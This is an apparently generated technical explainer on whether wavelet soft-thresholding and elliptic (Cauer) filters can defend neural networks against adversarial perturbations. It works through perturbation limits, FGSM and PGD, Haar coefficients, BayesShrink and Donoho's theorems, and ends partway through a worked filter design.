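# Wavelet and elliptic filters as a defence of neural networks against adversarial noise

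## What adversarial noise is and why one would filter it out

Adversarial noise is a small change to an image, a sound recording or another signal, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. People often don't notice the change in an image. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, mentions image systems that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. It classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters only the input and not the trained network.

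One proposed defence is to filter the input before it reaches the network. The filter could use wavelet thresholding, which splits a signal into coarse and fine parts and shrinks the weak ones, or it could be an elliptic filter, which cuts off a range of frequencies very sharply. Whether either can work depends on the noise, and adversarial noise differs in one important way from the hiss and grain that engineers usually filter out.

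### The perturbation and its size limit

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour of each pixel. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, called the adversarial perturbation, and the network receives x + δ. The perturbation needs a size limit, because without one the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies the limit on the grounds that a small enough change should not alter the true class, so a network that changes its answer has made an error.

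Researchers mostly use one of two limits. Under the L-infinity limit, no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs commonly rescale to the range from 0 to 1. If ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all the values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3 per cent of the range.

The L2 limit caps the overall length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Under an L2 limit of 1, the attacker can change one value from 0 to 1, or change every value by 1/388, which is less than a single level. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 12.2, so a figure for ε means little unless one knows which limit it refers to.

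Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit matches real attackers well, but argue that a system which fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

To find a good δ, attackers use the network's loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each input value, whether raising it makes matters worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step in the harmful direction:

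δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has become the standard test. FGSM is still useful as a quick check, but Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack, because many defences that stop it almost completely fail against stronger attacks.

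### Why it differs from random noise

Consider a very simple classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and decides by whether the total, w·x, lies above a threshold. A perturbation changes this score by w·δ. Suppose that all n weights have the same size a, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

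ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εan

Now let a coin toss decide each sign instead. The individual changes are just as large, but roughly half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift (its standard deviation) is only εa√n. The aligned perturbation is √n times as effective as the random one, and for the 224 by 224 colour image, with n = 150,528, that factor is about 388. (With weights of unequal size the factor is smaller, so 388 is the most that this image size allows.)

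If a = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 4.72, and the random one typically shifts it by 0.012. If the score started 1 above the threshold, the attacker could push it below by changing each value by less than two levels out of 255. With random signs, each value would have to change by about 2.6 times the full range from dark to bright for the score to typically shift by 1.

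Goodfellow and colleagues saw a related effect in training. Their network misread 89.4 per cent of FGSM images of handwritten digits. Training it on digits with random noise of the same maximum size only reduced the error to 86.2 per cent, whereas training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes a linear classifier's answer, where d is the number of input values. The paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes curve only slightly, and its experiments on deep networks agreed closely with the result. The ratio is only roughly √d. In a worked linear example with 2,500 inputs, where √d is 50, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*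 (2015) gives a ratio of at least 15.

Real networks are not linear, and the linear account does not fully explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with markedly more bends between them than along a random direction. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' starting assumption. However, the theorem requires only that the class boundary be nearly flat, so the advantage of aligned noise over random noise does not depend on the linear account.

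A filter can remove most of the energy of adversarial noise, which would be a good result in ordinary denoising, and still fail to correct the network's answer. In the example above, a filter that removed 90 per cent of the energy evenly would leave about 32 per cent of the amplitude. That would still shift the score by 1.49, enough to keep the answer wrong.

### Frequency, and the idea of the defence

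A filter might do better if it could remove the noise selectively, and one way to try this is to filter by frequency. One can write any signal as a sum of regular waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In a sound, frequency is the number of cycles per second, which is low for a mains hum and high for a hiss. In an image, it is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. A clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while hair, fabric and sharp edges need high ones. At the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, light and dark alternate from each pixel to the next. Natural photographs have most of their content at low frequencies.

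The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the spectrum of an attacked image is the image's own spectrum plus that of the perturbation. If the perturbation lies mostly where the image has little content, a filter can suppress those frequencies at small cost. The Wiener filter, a classical denoising tool, expresses this in a formula. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, adapted it to adversarial noise. It multiplies the content at each frequency by

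G = |X|² / (|X|² + |R|²)

where |X|² is the power of the clean image at that frequency and |R|² the power of the perturbation. Where the image is nine times as powerful as the noise, the filter keeps 90 per cent of the amplitude. Where the noise is nine times as powerful, it keeps 10 per cent. If the ratio were the same at every frequency, G would be a constant, and the filter would dim image and noise together without separating them at all.

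The defence therefore assumes that the noise lies in a particular frequency range, usually at high frequencies. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), a paper on unauthorised image-to-video generation, lists JPEG compression, added random noise and a cleaner built on bilateral filtering (smoothing that spares edges) as common ways to suppress high-frequency adversarial perturbations. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that attacked images match clean ones at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones.

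The definition of δ does not guarantee this, however. A limit of 8/255 permits both a fine checkerboard and an even brightening of the whole picture by 8 levels, which has zero frequency. In the linear example, the best perturbation is ε times the signs of the weights, so its frequencies depend on the classifier. For trained networks, the frequencies of the noise have to be measured.

Even a filter that removes most frequencies may hinder an attacker less than expected. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker confined to a random subspace of m dimensions out of d, and found that the shortest successful perturbation grows by a factor of √(d/m). With only 1 per cent of the dimensions left, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as long, which might still be imperceptible. The frequencies that a filter lets through are not a random subspace, so the figure does not carry over directly,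 but it is a reason not to assume that blocking 99 per cent of the frequencies removes 99 per cent of the danger.

### The two aims of a filter

Kapoor and colleagues define an ideal filter g as one where g(x) = x for every clean image x and g(x + δ) = x for its attacked version. No filter can meet both conditions in every case, because x + δ is itself an image that somebody might submit in good faith. In practice, g should leave clean inputs nearly unchanged and bring attacked inputs close to their clean originals.

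These aims pull against each other. For a linear filter, meaning one whose output for a sum is the sum of its outputs for the parts, the error on an attacked input is

g(x + δ) − x = (g(x) − x) + g(δ)

The term in brackets is the detail the filter has destroyed, and g(δ) is the noise that got through. Cutting off more of the high frequencies shrinks g(δ) but destroys more detail. Wavelet thresholding is not linear, so its error does not separate exactly into these two terms, but raising the threshold also removes more noise at the expense of detail.

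Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly with its filter in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) measured the clean accuracy of Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 images without retraining it. Its accuracy was 95.6 per cent with no filter, 91.1 per cent with wavelet thresholding, and 85.5 per cent with a plain low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies.

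Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are rare and errors on attacked inputs do little harm. If the filter gained 45 points on attacked inputs and all errors were equally harmful, it would outweigh the 4.5-point loss on clean inputs only when more than one input in eleven was an attack. Where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, as with a face recognition lock, the filter can be worth using even if attacks are rarer.

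### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knew when computing δ. An attacker unaware of the filter g may know the network f completely, but computes δ only to make f(x + δ) wrong. The filter then acts on a perturbation that was not designed to survive it. Shaham and colleagues call this the gray-box setting. In their black-box setting, the attacker also lacks access to the network and computes δ against a substitute model. Such perturbations often also work against f. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows both the network and the filter and computes δ to make f(g(x + δ)) wrong.

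In the linear example, if the filter is a matrix G, the filtered score w·G(x + δ) equals (Gᵀw)·(x + δ), so the filter and classifier together form a linear classifier with weights Gᵀw. An attacker who knows the filter can align δ with these weights, rather than with w as an unaware attacker would, and regain the advantage over random noise. The shift in the score will still be smaller if the filter has shrunk the weights.

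Results from different levels are therefore not comparable, even for the same defence. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) report in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that their best defence stopped 60 per cent of strong gray-box attacks and 90 per cent of strong black-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues, who used special training and no filter, measured 46 per cent accuracy on small colour images against an attacker with full knowledge, and more than 64 per cent against attacks carried over from other models. A weak attack can also make a filter look useless. When Shaham and colleagues carried perturbations over from Inception-v3 to its successor, those with an L2 length below about 8 per cent of the image's did little damage, so a filter had little to repair.

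An informed attacker can always use the perturbation that an unaware attacker would have used, so robust accuracy against the best informed attack cannot be higher than against an unaware one. A test with an unaware attacker therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Failing it is enough to reject a filter, but passing it is only what Carlini and colleagues call the "absolute bare-minimum". They hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and may keep secret only something that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The settings of a fixed filter make a poor secret, because an attacker can try the handful of plausible ones. If a published test shows a filter holding up better against an informed attacker than against an unaware one, the informed attack was probably badly made.

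## How wavelet thresholding removes noise

A low-pass filter treats every part of an image the same way. If it removes the finest variations from a portrait with adversarial noise, it blurs the eyelashes as well as the wall behind them. A wavelet transform also separates a signal by scale, but it records where each detail is, so a denoiser can keep fine detail where the image has plenty of it and delete it where the image is smooth.

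Wavelet thresholding turns the image into wavelet coefficients, sets the small coefficients to zero (usually shrinking the others as well), and transforms the result back into pixels. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) points out that the transform and its inverse lose no information, so only the thresholding step removes noise.

### The Haar transform of four pixels

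The simplest wavelet is the Haar wavelet. In one dimension, it replaces two neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2, which is a low-pass result, and (a − b)/√2, which is a high-pass result. For an image, the transform does this along the rows and then down the columns. Each block of four pixels, with p and q above r and s, becomes four coefficients:

LL = (p + q + r + s)/2

LH = (p + q − r − s)/2

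HL = (p − q + r − s)/2

HH = (p − q − r + s)/2

LL is twice the average brightness of the block. LH compares the top with the bottom, HL compares the left with the right (some authors swap these two names), and HH compares one diagonal with the other. The LL values of all the blocks form a coarse copy of the image at half the width and height, and the other three sets of values hold the detail. The four sets are called sub-bands. For one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, each sub-band has 112 by 112 coefficients. A second level of the transform applies the same step to the LL sub-band, a third level to the new LL, and so on.

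The transform is orthonormal, so the squares of the four coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the four pixels. The inverse is just as simple. For instance, p = (LL + LH + HL + HH)/2.

A nearly flat block with brightness levels 120 and 124 in the top row and 118 and 122 in the bottom row has coefficients LL = 242, LH = 2, HL = −4 and HH = 0. A checkerboard with +e and −e in the top row and −e and +e in the bottom row has HH = 2e, and its other coefficients are zero. The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so adding a checkerboard with e = 8 changes only the block's HH, from 0 to 16. If the denoiser sets HH back to zero, the inverse transform returns the original block exactly.

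Thresholding does little to remove a constant shift. Adding e to all four pixels adds 2e to LL and nothing to the other sub-bands, so a shift of 8 levels raises LL from 242 to 258, and thresholding the others cannot reduce it. Denoising programs normally leave LL unchanged because it holds most of the image's energy. Thresholding LL would hardly help anyway, since a rule that subtracts the same amount from 242 and 258 leaves them 16 apart.

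Most patterns fall between these two, and which subbands they end up in depends partly on how they line up with the blocks. If a checkerboard has squares two pixels wide that coincide with the blocks, the first level of the transform puts it in LL, and only the second level separates it out as detail. If the same pattern is shifted one pixel to the right, the first level puts it in HL.

The defence can therefore work only to the extent that the perturbation lies in the detail sub-bands, and designers of such defences disagree about how much of it does. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) describe perturbations as generally high-frequency in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, whereas Prakash and colleagues deny that they are mostly high-frequency.

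### Hard and soft thresholding

In a smooth region, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the detail coefficients are close to zero. An edge produces large coefficients, but only in the blocks it crosses. A photograph therefore has a few large detail coefficients and many small ones, a property known as sparsity. An orthonormal transform spreads independent random pixel noise over all the coefficients, with the same standard deviation in each. A small coefficient is therefore probably mostly noise, and a large one is probably mostly image.

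Hard thresholding keeps a coefficient c if it is at least as large as a threshold t and deletes it otherwise:

H(c) = c if |c| ≥ t, and 0 if |c| < t

Soft thresholding also moves the surviving coefficients towards zero by t:

S(c) = sign(c) · max(|c| − t, 0)

With a threshold of t = 5, the coefficients 3, −6 and 40 become 0, −6 and 40 under the hard rule, and 0, −1 and 35 under the soft rule. Unlike the soft rule, the hard rule has a jump at the threshold, so a coefficient of 4.99 becomes 0 while one of 5.01 stays at 5.01.

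Mustafa et al. and Prakash et al. both chose soft thresholding, partly because they thought the hard rule blurs images too much. That can be true only if the hard threshold is set higher, because at the same threshold both rules delete the same coefficients and the soft rule also weakens the rest. A better reason is that the soft rule is continuous, whereas under the hard rule a tiny change in a pixel can switch a whole wavelet on or off.

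Soft thresholding removes noise only from coefficients near or below the threshold t. If t = 5 and a perturbation moves a coefficient from 40 to 45, the output moves from 35 to 40, so the whole perturbation remains. Strong edges and heavy texture produce large coefficients, so in those areas soft thresholding leaves the noise at full strength and also removes some of the image.

JPEG compression works on a similar principle, but it uses fixed tables to round coefficients of every size. Prakash and colleagues preferred wavelets partly because important image features mostly have large coefficients, which thresholding changes less.

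### Choosing the threshold

Thresholds depend on the standard deviation of the noise, σ, which the denoiser often has to estimate from the image itself. The usual estimate comes from the finest HH sub-band, where photographs have little content:

σ = median|HH| / 0.6745

Half of all values drawn from a Gaussian distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so for pure Gaussian noise, dividing the median absolute value of the wavelet coefficients by 0.6745 gives the noise's standard deviation. The median is a sensible choice because a few large coefficients from edges barely affect it.

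The universal threshold, used in the method called VisuShrink, is

t = σ√(2 ln N)

where N is the number of coefficients. It is high enough that pure Gaussian noise will probably not exceed it anywhere. A 224 by 224 channel has N = 50,176, which makes the square root 4.65. For noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the threshold is about 37/255, and the chance that none of 50,176 pure noise coefficients exceeds it is about 85 per cent.

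This removes detail along with the noise. If a vertical edge runs down the middle of a block and the two sides differ by h levels, the HL coefficient has size h. The universal threshold erases every such edge with a contrast below 37 levels and reduces an edge of 100 levels to 63. Strong outlines survive at lower contrast, while skin texture, grass and faint lettering may disappear.

BayesShrink instead sets a separate threshold for each sub-band:

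t = σ² / σ_x

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the clean image's coefficients in that sub-band. Prakash and colleagues explain the formula as an approximation to the threshold with the smallest expected squared error, if the coefficients follow a generalised Gaussian distribution (a family that includes sharply peaked distributions with long tails). The clean coefficients are not available, so the method estimates σ_x. As Mustafa and colleagues set it out, the denoiser averages the squared coefficients of the noisy sub-band, subtracts σ², and takes the square root. If σ² is at least as large as the average, the sub-band seems to hold nothing but noise, and the method sets the threshold to the largest coefficient, which deletes them all.

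For the same noise of 8/255, BayesShrink sets a threshold of about 2.5/255 in a sub-band whose signal has a standard deviation of 0.10. The edge of 100 levels would keep a contrast of 97.5. If the signal's standard deviation is only 0.01, the threshold rises to about 25/255, so BayesShrink filters sub-bands with weak signals more heavily.

BayesShrink also leaves more noise. At a threshold of 2.5/255, about three quarters of pure noise coefficients with a standard deviation of 8/255 would survive. This is acceptable when the aim is a good-looking picture, because heavy texture hides noise from the eye, but a neural network may well still respond to it. BayesShrink nevertheless worked better than the universal threshold in both defence papers' experiments.

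Both defences first convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels. They then apply a wavelet transform to each channel, shrink the coefficients using BayesShrink with soft thresholding, invert the transform and convert back to red, green and blue. Prakash and colleagues used a fixed σ instead of estimating the noise in each image. They searched a small range of values on 300 images and used 0.04 against every attack, which is about 10 levels on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

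### What Donoho and Johnstone proved

The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed the theory behind the universal threshold. *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* (Donoho, 1995) begins with a case that resembles an adversarial attack. The noise is "chosen by a clever opponent to cause the most damage", and the only restriction is that it may change each wavelet coefficient by at most b. The value of b is known, and the denoiser applies soft thresholding with t = b.

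If a coefficient's true value is θ, its worst squared error is then the smaller of θ² and 4b². There are two parts to the argument:

- A coefficient survives only if its observed size exceeds b. The true value must then have the same sign, and after shrinking by b the result lies between zero and θ. The error is therefore at most |θ|, as it also is when the rule sets the coefficient to zero.
- The opponent can move the coefficient by at most b, and the threshold moves it by at most another b, so the error is at most 2b.

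Donoho proves that the worst total error of soft thresholding is at most four times that of any other method, over any class of signals that still contains a signal after its coefficients are shrunk or their signs are flipped. Among methods that never return a coefficient larger than the true one, soft thresholding has the lowest worst-case error for every signal.

With no filter, the opponent can cause an error of b² in every coefficient. Soft thresholding raises this worst case to 4b² in the large coefficients and lowers it only where the image's own coefficients are small or zero. If every coefficient is either large or zero, thresholding lowers the worst total error only when fewer than a quarter of them are large, so the method needs a sparse signal even against this opponent.

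Donoho then turns to random noise, which he assumes to be independent and Gaussian with a known σ. With a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, the largest of N such values stays below the universal threshold, σ√(2 ln N), and the noise behaves like the opponent's with b equal to that threshold. He proves that, with high probability, the denoised signal is at least as smooth as the original, up to a constant factor, under a wide range of measures of smoothness, and that a blank signal comes back exactly blank. He also proves that the average squared error is within a factor proportional to log N of the best that any method could achieve. This holds over many classes of signals at once, without specifying the signal's class in advance. Donoho adds that thresholding Fourier coefficients cannot achieve anything similarly broad, and he extends the results to images.

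Behind the second result lies an explicit bound, which Donoho takes from his earlier work with Johnstone:

expected squared error ≤ (2 ln N + 1) · (σ² + Σ min(θ², σ²))

The sum is the error of an imaginary denoiser with an oracle that identifies the coefficients worth keeping. For the 224 by 224 channel, the factor in front is 22.6. If K coefficients are large and the rest are zero, the bound is lower than the unfiltered error of Nσ² only when K is below about 2,200, or 4.4 per cent of the total. The actual error after thresholding can be much lower than the bound, but the theory guarantees an improvement only for very sparse images. In *Minimax estimation via wavelet shrinkage*, Donoho and Johnstone (1998) argue that sparsity is realistic because many real objects have sparse wavelet transforms.

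### The assumptions against adversarial noise

Shaham and colleagues cite this theory when they introduce soft thresholding as a defence. Sparsity is a property of the image, so it holds about as well for an attacked photograph as for a grainy one. The theory's assumptions about the noise, however, may not hold for an attack.

Where the gradient is nonzero, FGSM changes each value by exactly +ε or −ε, so a first-level HH coefficient of the noise can only be 0, ±ε or ±2ε. With ε = 8/255, its magnitude never exceeds 16/255, which is less than half the universal threshold for Gaussian noise of the same strength. Because adversarial noise is not Gaussian, using the universal threshold removes more of the image than necessary.

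The noise estimate can also be badly wrong. On a flat grey picture, an FGSM-like perturbation of 8 levels with independent random signs gives a median |HH| of 8 levels, from which the formula gives σ = 11.9 and a universal threshold of 55. A checkerboard of the same 8 levels gives a threshold of 110. A constant shift of 8 levels gives a threshold of zero, as does any other perturbation that stays out of the finest HH sub-band. All three perturbations satisfy the same L-infinity limit. Using a fixed σ avoids this problem, but whoever sets it has to guess how strong the attack will be.

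Noise can be independent in two senses. First, the noise in one pixel can be independent of the noise in the next. Adversarial noise may lack this independence without much harm to the theory, because the oracle bound requires only that the noise in the coefficients be jointly Gaussian with limited variance. Second, the noise can be independent of the image. Mustafa and colleagues assume this for adversarial noise when they add the variance of the perturbation to that of the image to derive the BayesShrink threshold. But an attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the network, so there is no general reason to expect the perturbation to be independent of the image.

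Correlation between the noise and the clean coefficients affects some sub-bands more than others. If the clean coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the noise is independent of them with a standard deviation of 8/255, BayesShrink sets a threshold of about 8/255. With a correlation of −0.5, the two would partly cancel, the measured variance would fall below the noise variance σ², and BayesShrink would delete the whole sub-band. In a busier sub-band, where the clean coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.10, the same correlation would raise the threshold only from 2.5/255 to about 3.0/255. A correlation of −0.5 is strong and was chosen for illustration, and real perturbations may be much less correlated with the clean coefficients.

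The most serious mismatch is that Donoho and Johnstone bound the squared error, which is already small for an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation does its damage by aligning with the network's weights, which the theory doesn't account for. Even if whatever remains of the perturbation after thresholding is smooth, it can still align with the weights.

Several of these objections do not apply to Donoho's theorem about the clever opponent. It does not require the noise to be Gaussian or independent of the image. It requires only a limit on the change in each coefficient, which follows from an L-infinity limit on the pixels. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no first-level Haar coefficient changes by more than 2ε, and this limit doubles with each further level. For ε = 8/255, the thresholds would have to be 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 at the first three levels. The coefficient for a step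 of given contrast also doubles with each level, so at every level thresholding removes a step of up to 16/255 across the middle of a block. However, the guarantee still concerns squared error, and it is weakest for large coefficients, including nearly all of LL.

A more modest case for the defence does not rely on these theorems. Prakash and colleagues argue that the wavelet coefficients of natural images follow regular patterns, and that the usual attacks ignore frequency content and so tend to push an image away from those patterns. Thresholding would then move the image part of the way back. This is plausible when the attacker is unaware of the filter, and experiments can test it. It gives no reason to expect the same when the attacker computes the perturbation to account for the thresholding.

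### When thresholding cannot enlarge a perturbation

With a fixed threshold and an orthonormal wavelet, soft thresholding never increases the L2 distance between two inputs, however the attacker chose the perturbation.

Consider two coefficients a and c, and apply the soft rule to both. If both are below the threshold in size, both become zero and the distance between them vanishes. If both are above it with the same sign, each moves by t in the same direction and the distance stays the same. If they are above it with opposite signs, they move towards each other, and the distance shrinks by 2t. The remaining case has |a| above t and |c| at or below it. The outputs are then |a| − t apart, which is no more than |a| − |c| and hence no more than the original distance. In every case,

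|S(a) − S(c)| ≤ |a − c|

An orthonormal transform preserves L2 distances, and so does its inverse. If g is the whole procedure, it follows that

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The guarantee that the denoiser does not enlarge a change in its input still holds if the thresholds differ between sub-bands or the LL sub-band is left unchanged, as long as these choices do not depend on the input. Hard thresholding lacks this guarantee because its output jumps at the threshold. With t = 5, raising a coefficient by 0.02, from 4.99 to 5.01, raises the output from 0 to 5.01.

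Such a filter therefore cannot increase the L2 length of an attacker's perturbation. If the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance R of the filtered image g(x), then the network and filter together give the same answer for every input within R of x. However, a perturbation that only changes large coefficients, without changing their signs, passes through the filter at its full length.

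Thresholding can reduce a perturbation's L2 length and still increase the largest change to any pixel, which is what an L-infinity limit restricts. Suppose that a perturbation adds 8 levels to three pixels of a block and subtracts 8 from the fourth. It changes LL, LH and HL by 8 and HH by −8. If LL, LH and HL are large and HH was zero before the perturbation, the threshold removes only the change in HH. The four pixels then change by 12, 4, 4 and −4. The L2 length falls from 16 to about 13.9, but the largest change to any pixel rises from 8 to 12.

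The guarantee also fails if the denoiser estimates the threshold from the input, because a perturbation can then change the threshold and so alter coefficients that it did not change directly. With the median estimate and N = 50,176, the universal threshold is 6.9 times the median |HH|. An attacker could add or subtract a checkerboard with an amplitude of one level in each block, choosing the sign that increases |HH|. Every |HH| would then rise by 2, so the median would rise by 2 and the threshold by 13.8. This perturbation has an L2 length of 224 levels. In a busy picture, 5,000 of the 25,088 LH and HL coefficients might be large enough to exceed both the old and new thresholds. Each of these would shrink by a further 13.8, which alone would change the output by about 975 levels, more than four times the length of the perturbation.

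BayesShrink has the same weakness, mainly in quiet sub-bands. With σ fixed at 8 levels, a sub-band whose coefficients have a root mean square of 9 levels has a threshold of 15.5 levels. If the root mean square falls to 8.5 levels, the threshold rises to 22.3.

The guarantee does not cover any of the three published image defences described here. Mustafa et al. and Prakash et al. used BayesShrink, whose thresholds depend on the input, and a colour conversion that does not preserve distances. Shaham et al. used the biorthogonal wavelet bior3.1, which is not orthonormal, so the transform itself can enlarge some perturbations. A designer could restore the guarantee by using an orthonormal wavelet on each colour channel and fixing the thresholds in advance, but the thresholds would then no longer adapt to each image.

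## How an elliptic filter works and what it would do to adversarial noise

Soft thresholding removes more from some parts of an image than from others, depending on their content. An elliptic filter multiplies the content at each frequency by a fixed factor, called the gain, whatever the signal contains. The frequencies it lets through are called the passband, and those it suppresses are called the stopband. For a given complexity, the elliptic filter has the narrowest gap between the two of all the standard designs.

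### Two filters with almost the same name

The phrase "elliptical filter" can mean two things. Electronics Notes' *What is an Elliptic / Cauer Filter* gives "elliptical" as another name for the elliptic filter, which is also called the Cauer or Zolotarev filter. The name "elliptic" comes from the elliptic functions in the filter's mathematics.

The phrase could also describe a low-pass mask with the outline of an ellipse. A program takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of an image, keeps the coefficients that satisfy

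(u/a)² + (v/b)² ≤ 1

and deletes the rest. Here u is the number of times a wave repeats over the height of the image, v is the number of times it repeats over the width, and a and b set the size of the ellipse.

Research on adversarial noise more often uses simpler shapes. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a square mask. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses a circular mask to select the low-frequency amplitudes it copies from the input while a generative model rebuilds the image.

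An ellipse suits a non-square image better than a circle does. In an image with 480 rows and 640 columns, a circle of radius 120 lets through vertical variation that repeats every 4 pixels or more, but horizontal variation only if it repeats every 5.3 pixels or more, so it would blur vertical edges more than horizontal ones. An ellipse with a = 120 and b = 160 has a limit of 4 pixels in both directions and keeps about 20 per cent of the coefficients. An ellipse would also suit an image whose noise extends to lower frequencies in one direction than in the other, or a spectrogram, where one axis is time and the other is pitch.

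From here on, "elliptic filter" means the Cauer design.

### Ripple in exchange for sharpness

Recording Blogs writes the gain of a low-pass elliptic filter as

G = 1 / √(1 + ε²R_n²(ξ, ω/ω₀))

where ω is the frequency, ω₀ is the edge of the passband and n is the order, which measures the filter's complexity. The parameter ε sets the ripple in the passband and has nothing to do with the attacker's size limit, for which researchers happen to use the same letter. The stopband begins at ξω₀, so a value of ξ close to 1 means a sharp cut-off.

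R_n is the elliptic rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. In the passband it swings between −1 and 1, so the gain swings between 1 and 1/√(1 + ε²). In the stopband its absolute value is at least some large number D, so the gain is at most 1/√(1 + ε²D²). The denominator of R_n is zero at a few stopband frequencies, which the filter blocks completely.

The filter is so sharp because the ripples within each band all have the same height. Suppose a designer can tolerate an 11 per cent loss anywhere in the passband. A filter that loses 11 per cent at one frequency and much less everywhere else leaves most of that tolerance unused. Letting the other dips grow to the same depth lets the filter's response fall more steeply at the edge.

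Two older designs use the same formula with a simpler function in place of R_n. The Butterworth filter uses xⁿ, where x = ω/ω₀. Its gain falls slowly and without ripples. The Chebyshev filter (type I) uses the Chebyshev polynomial T_n(x), which ripples in the passband and then grows faster than xⁿ beyond it. A type II Chebyshev filter has its ripples in the stopband instead. *Design and Implementation of Butterworth, Chebyshev-I and Elliptic Filter for Speech Signal* (2020) compares the three designs on speech and finds, as theory predicts, that the elliptic filter is the steepest and the Butterworth filter the least steep.

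### A worked design

Suppose a speech recogniser receives sound at 16,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz. The designer wants a filter that keeps frequencies up to 4 kHz (the passband) and suppresses those from 5 kHz up (the stopband). In the passband, the gain may fall by up to 1 decibel (dB), to 0.891. In the stopband, the gain must be at most 0.01, a reduction of at least 40 dB.

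Designers usually start with the formula for an analogue circuit and use the bilinear transform to convert it to work on samples. The transform compresses the infinite range of analogue frequencies into 0 to 8 kHz, so a digital frequency of f Hz corresponds to the analogue frequency tan(πf/16,000). The passband edge of 4 kHz becomes 1 and the stopband edge of 5 kHz becomes 1.497, so ξ = 1.497.

Next, the designer needs to know how much larger the function in the formula must be at the stopband edge than at the passband edge:

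D = √((10⁴ − 1)/(10^0.1 − 1)) = 196.5

The required orders are then

Butterworth: ln D / ln ξ = 5.281/0.403 = 13.1

Chebyshev: arcosh D / arcosh ξ = 5.974/0.959 = 6.2

Elliptic: K(1/ξ) · K(√(1 − 1/D²)) / (K(√(1 − 1/ξ²)) · K(1/D)) = 4.04

where K is the complete elliptic integral, a standard function that mathematical software can evaluate. An order has to be a whole number, so the designs need orders 14, 7 and 5.

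An elliptic filter of order 4 falls just short of the specification, so one of order 5 exceeds it. With the ripple kept at 1 dB and the attenuation at 40 dB, the order 5 filter's stopband begins at about 4.5 kHz instead of 5 kHz, which halves the gap between the passband and the stopband. A Butterworth filter would need order 27 to achieve this, and a Chebyshev filter order 10.

The resulting gains, with all three filters set to lose exactly 1 dB at 4 kHz, are:

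| Design | Order | Gain at 4.5 kHz | Gain at 6 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterworth | 14 | 0.12 | 0.0000086 |
| Chebyshev, type I | 7 | 0.042 | 0.000089 |
| Elliptic | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0086 |

At 6 kHz the elliptic filter attenuates the least of the three, because its gain keeps rising back to 0.01 while the gain of the others continues to fall. This hardly matters for a defence, because a gain of 0.01 shrinks an image perturbation of 8 levels to 0.08 of a level, which disappears if the program rounds the result to whole levels.

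The elliptic filter computes each output sample y_t from the latest six input samples and its own five previous outputs:

y_t = 0.084x_t + 0.208x_{t−1} + 0.330x_{t−2} + 0.330x_{t−3} + 0.208x_{t−4} + 0.084x_{t−5} + 0.841y_{t−1} − 1.651y_{t−2} + 1.013y_{t−3} − 0.674y_{t−4} + 0.229y_{t−5}

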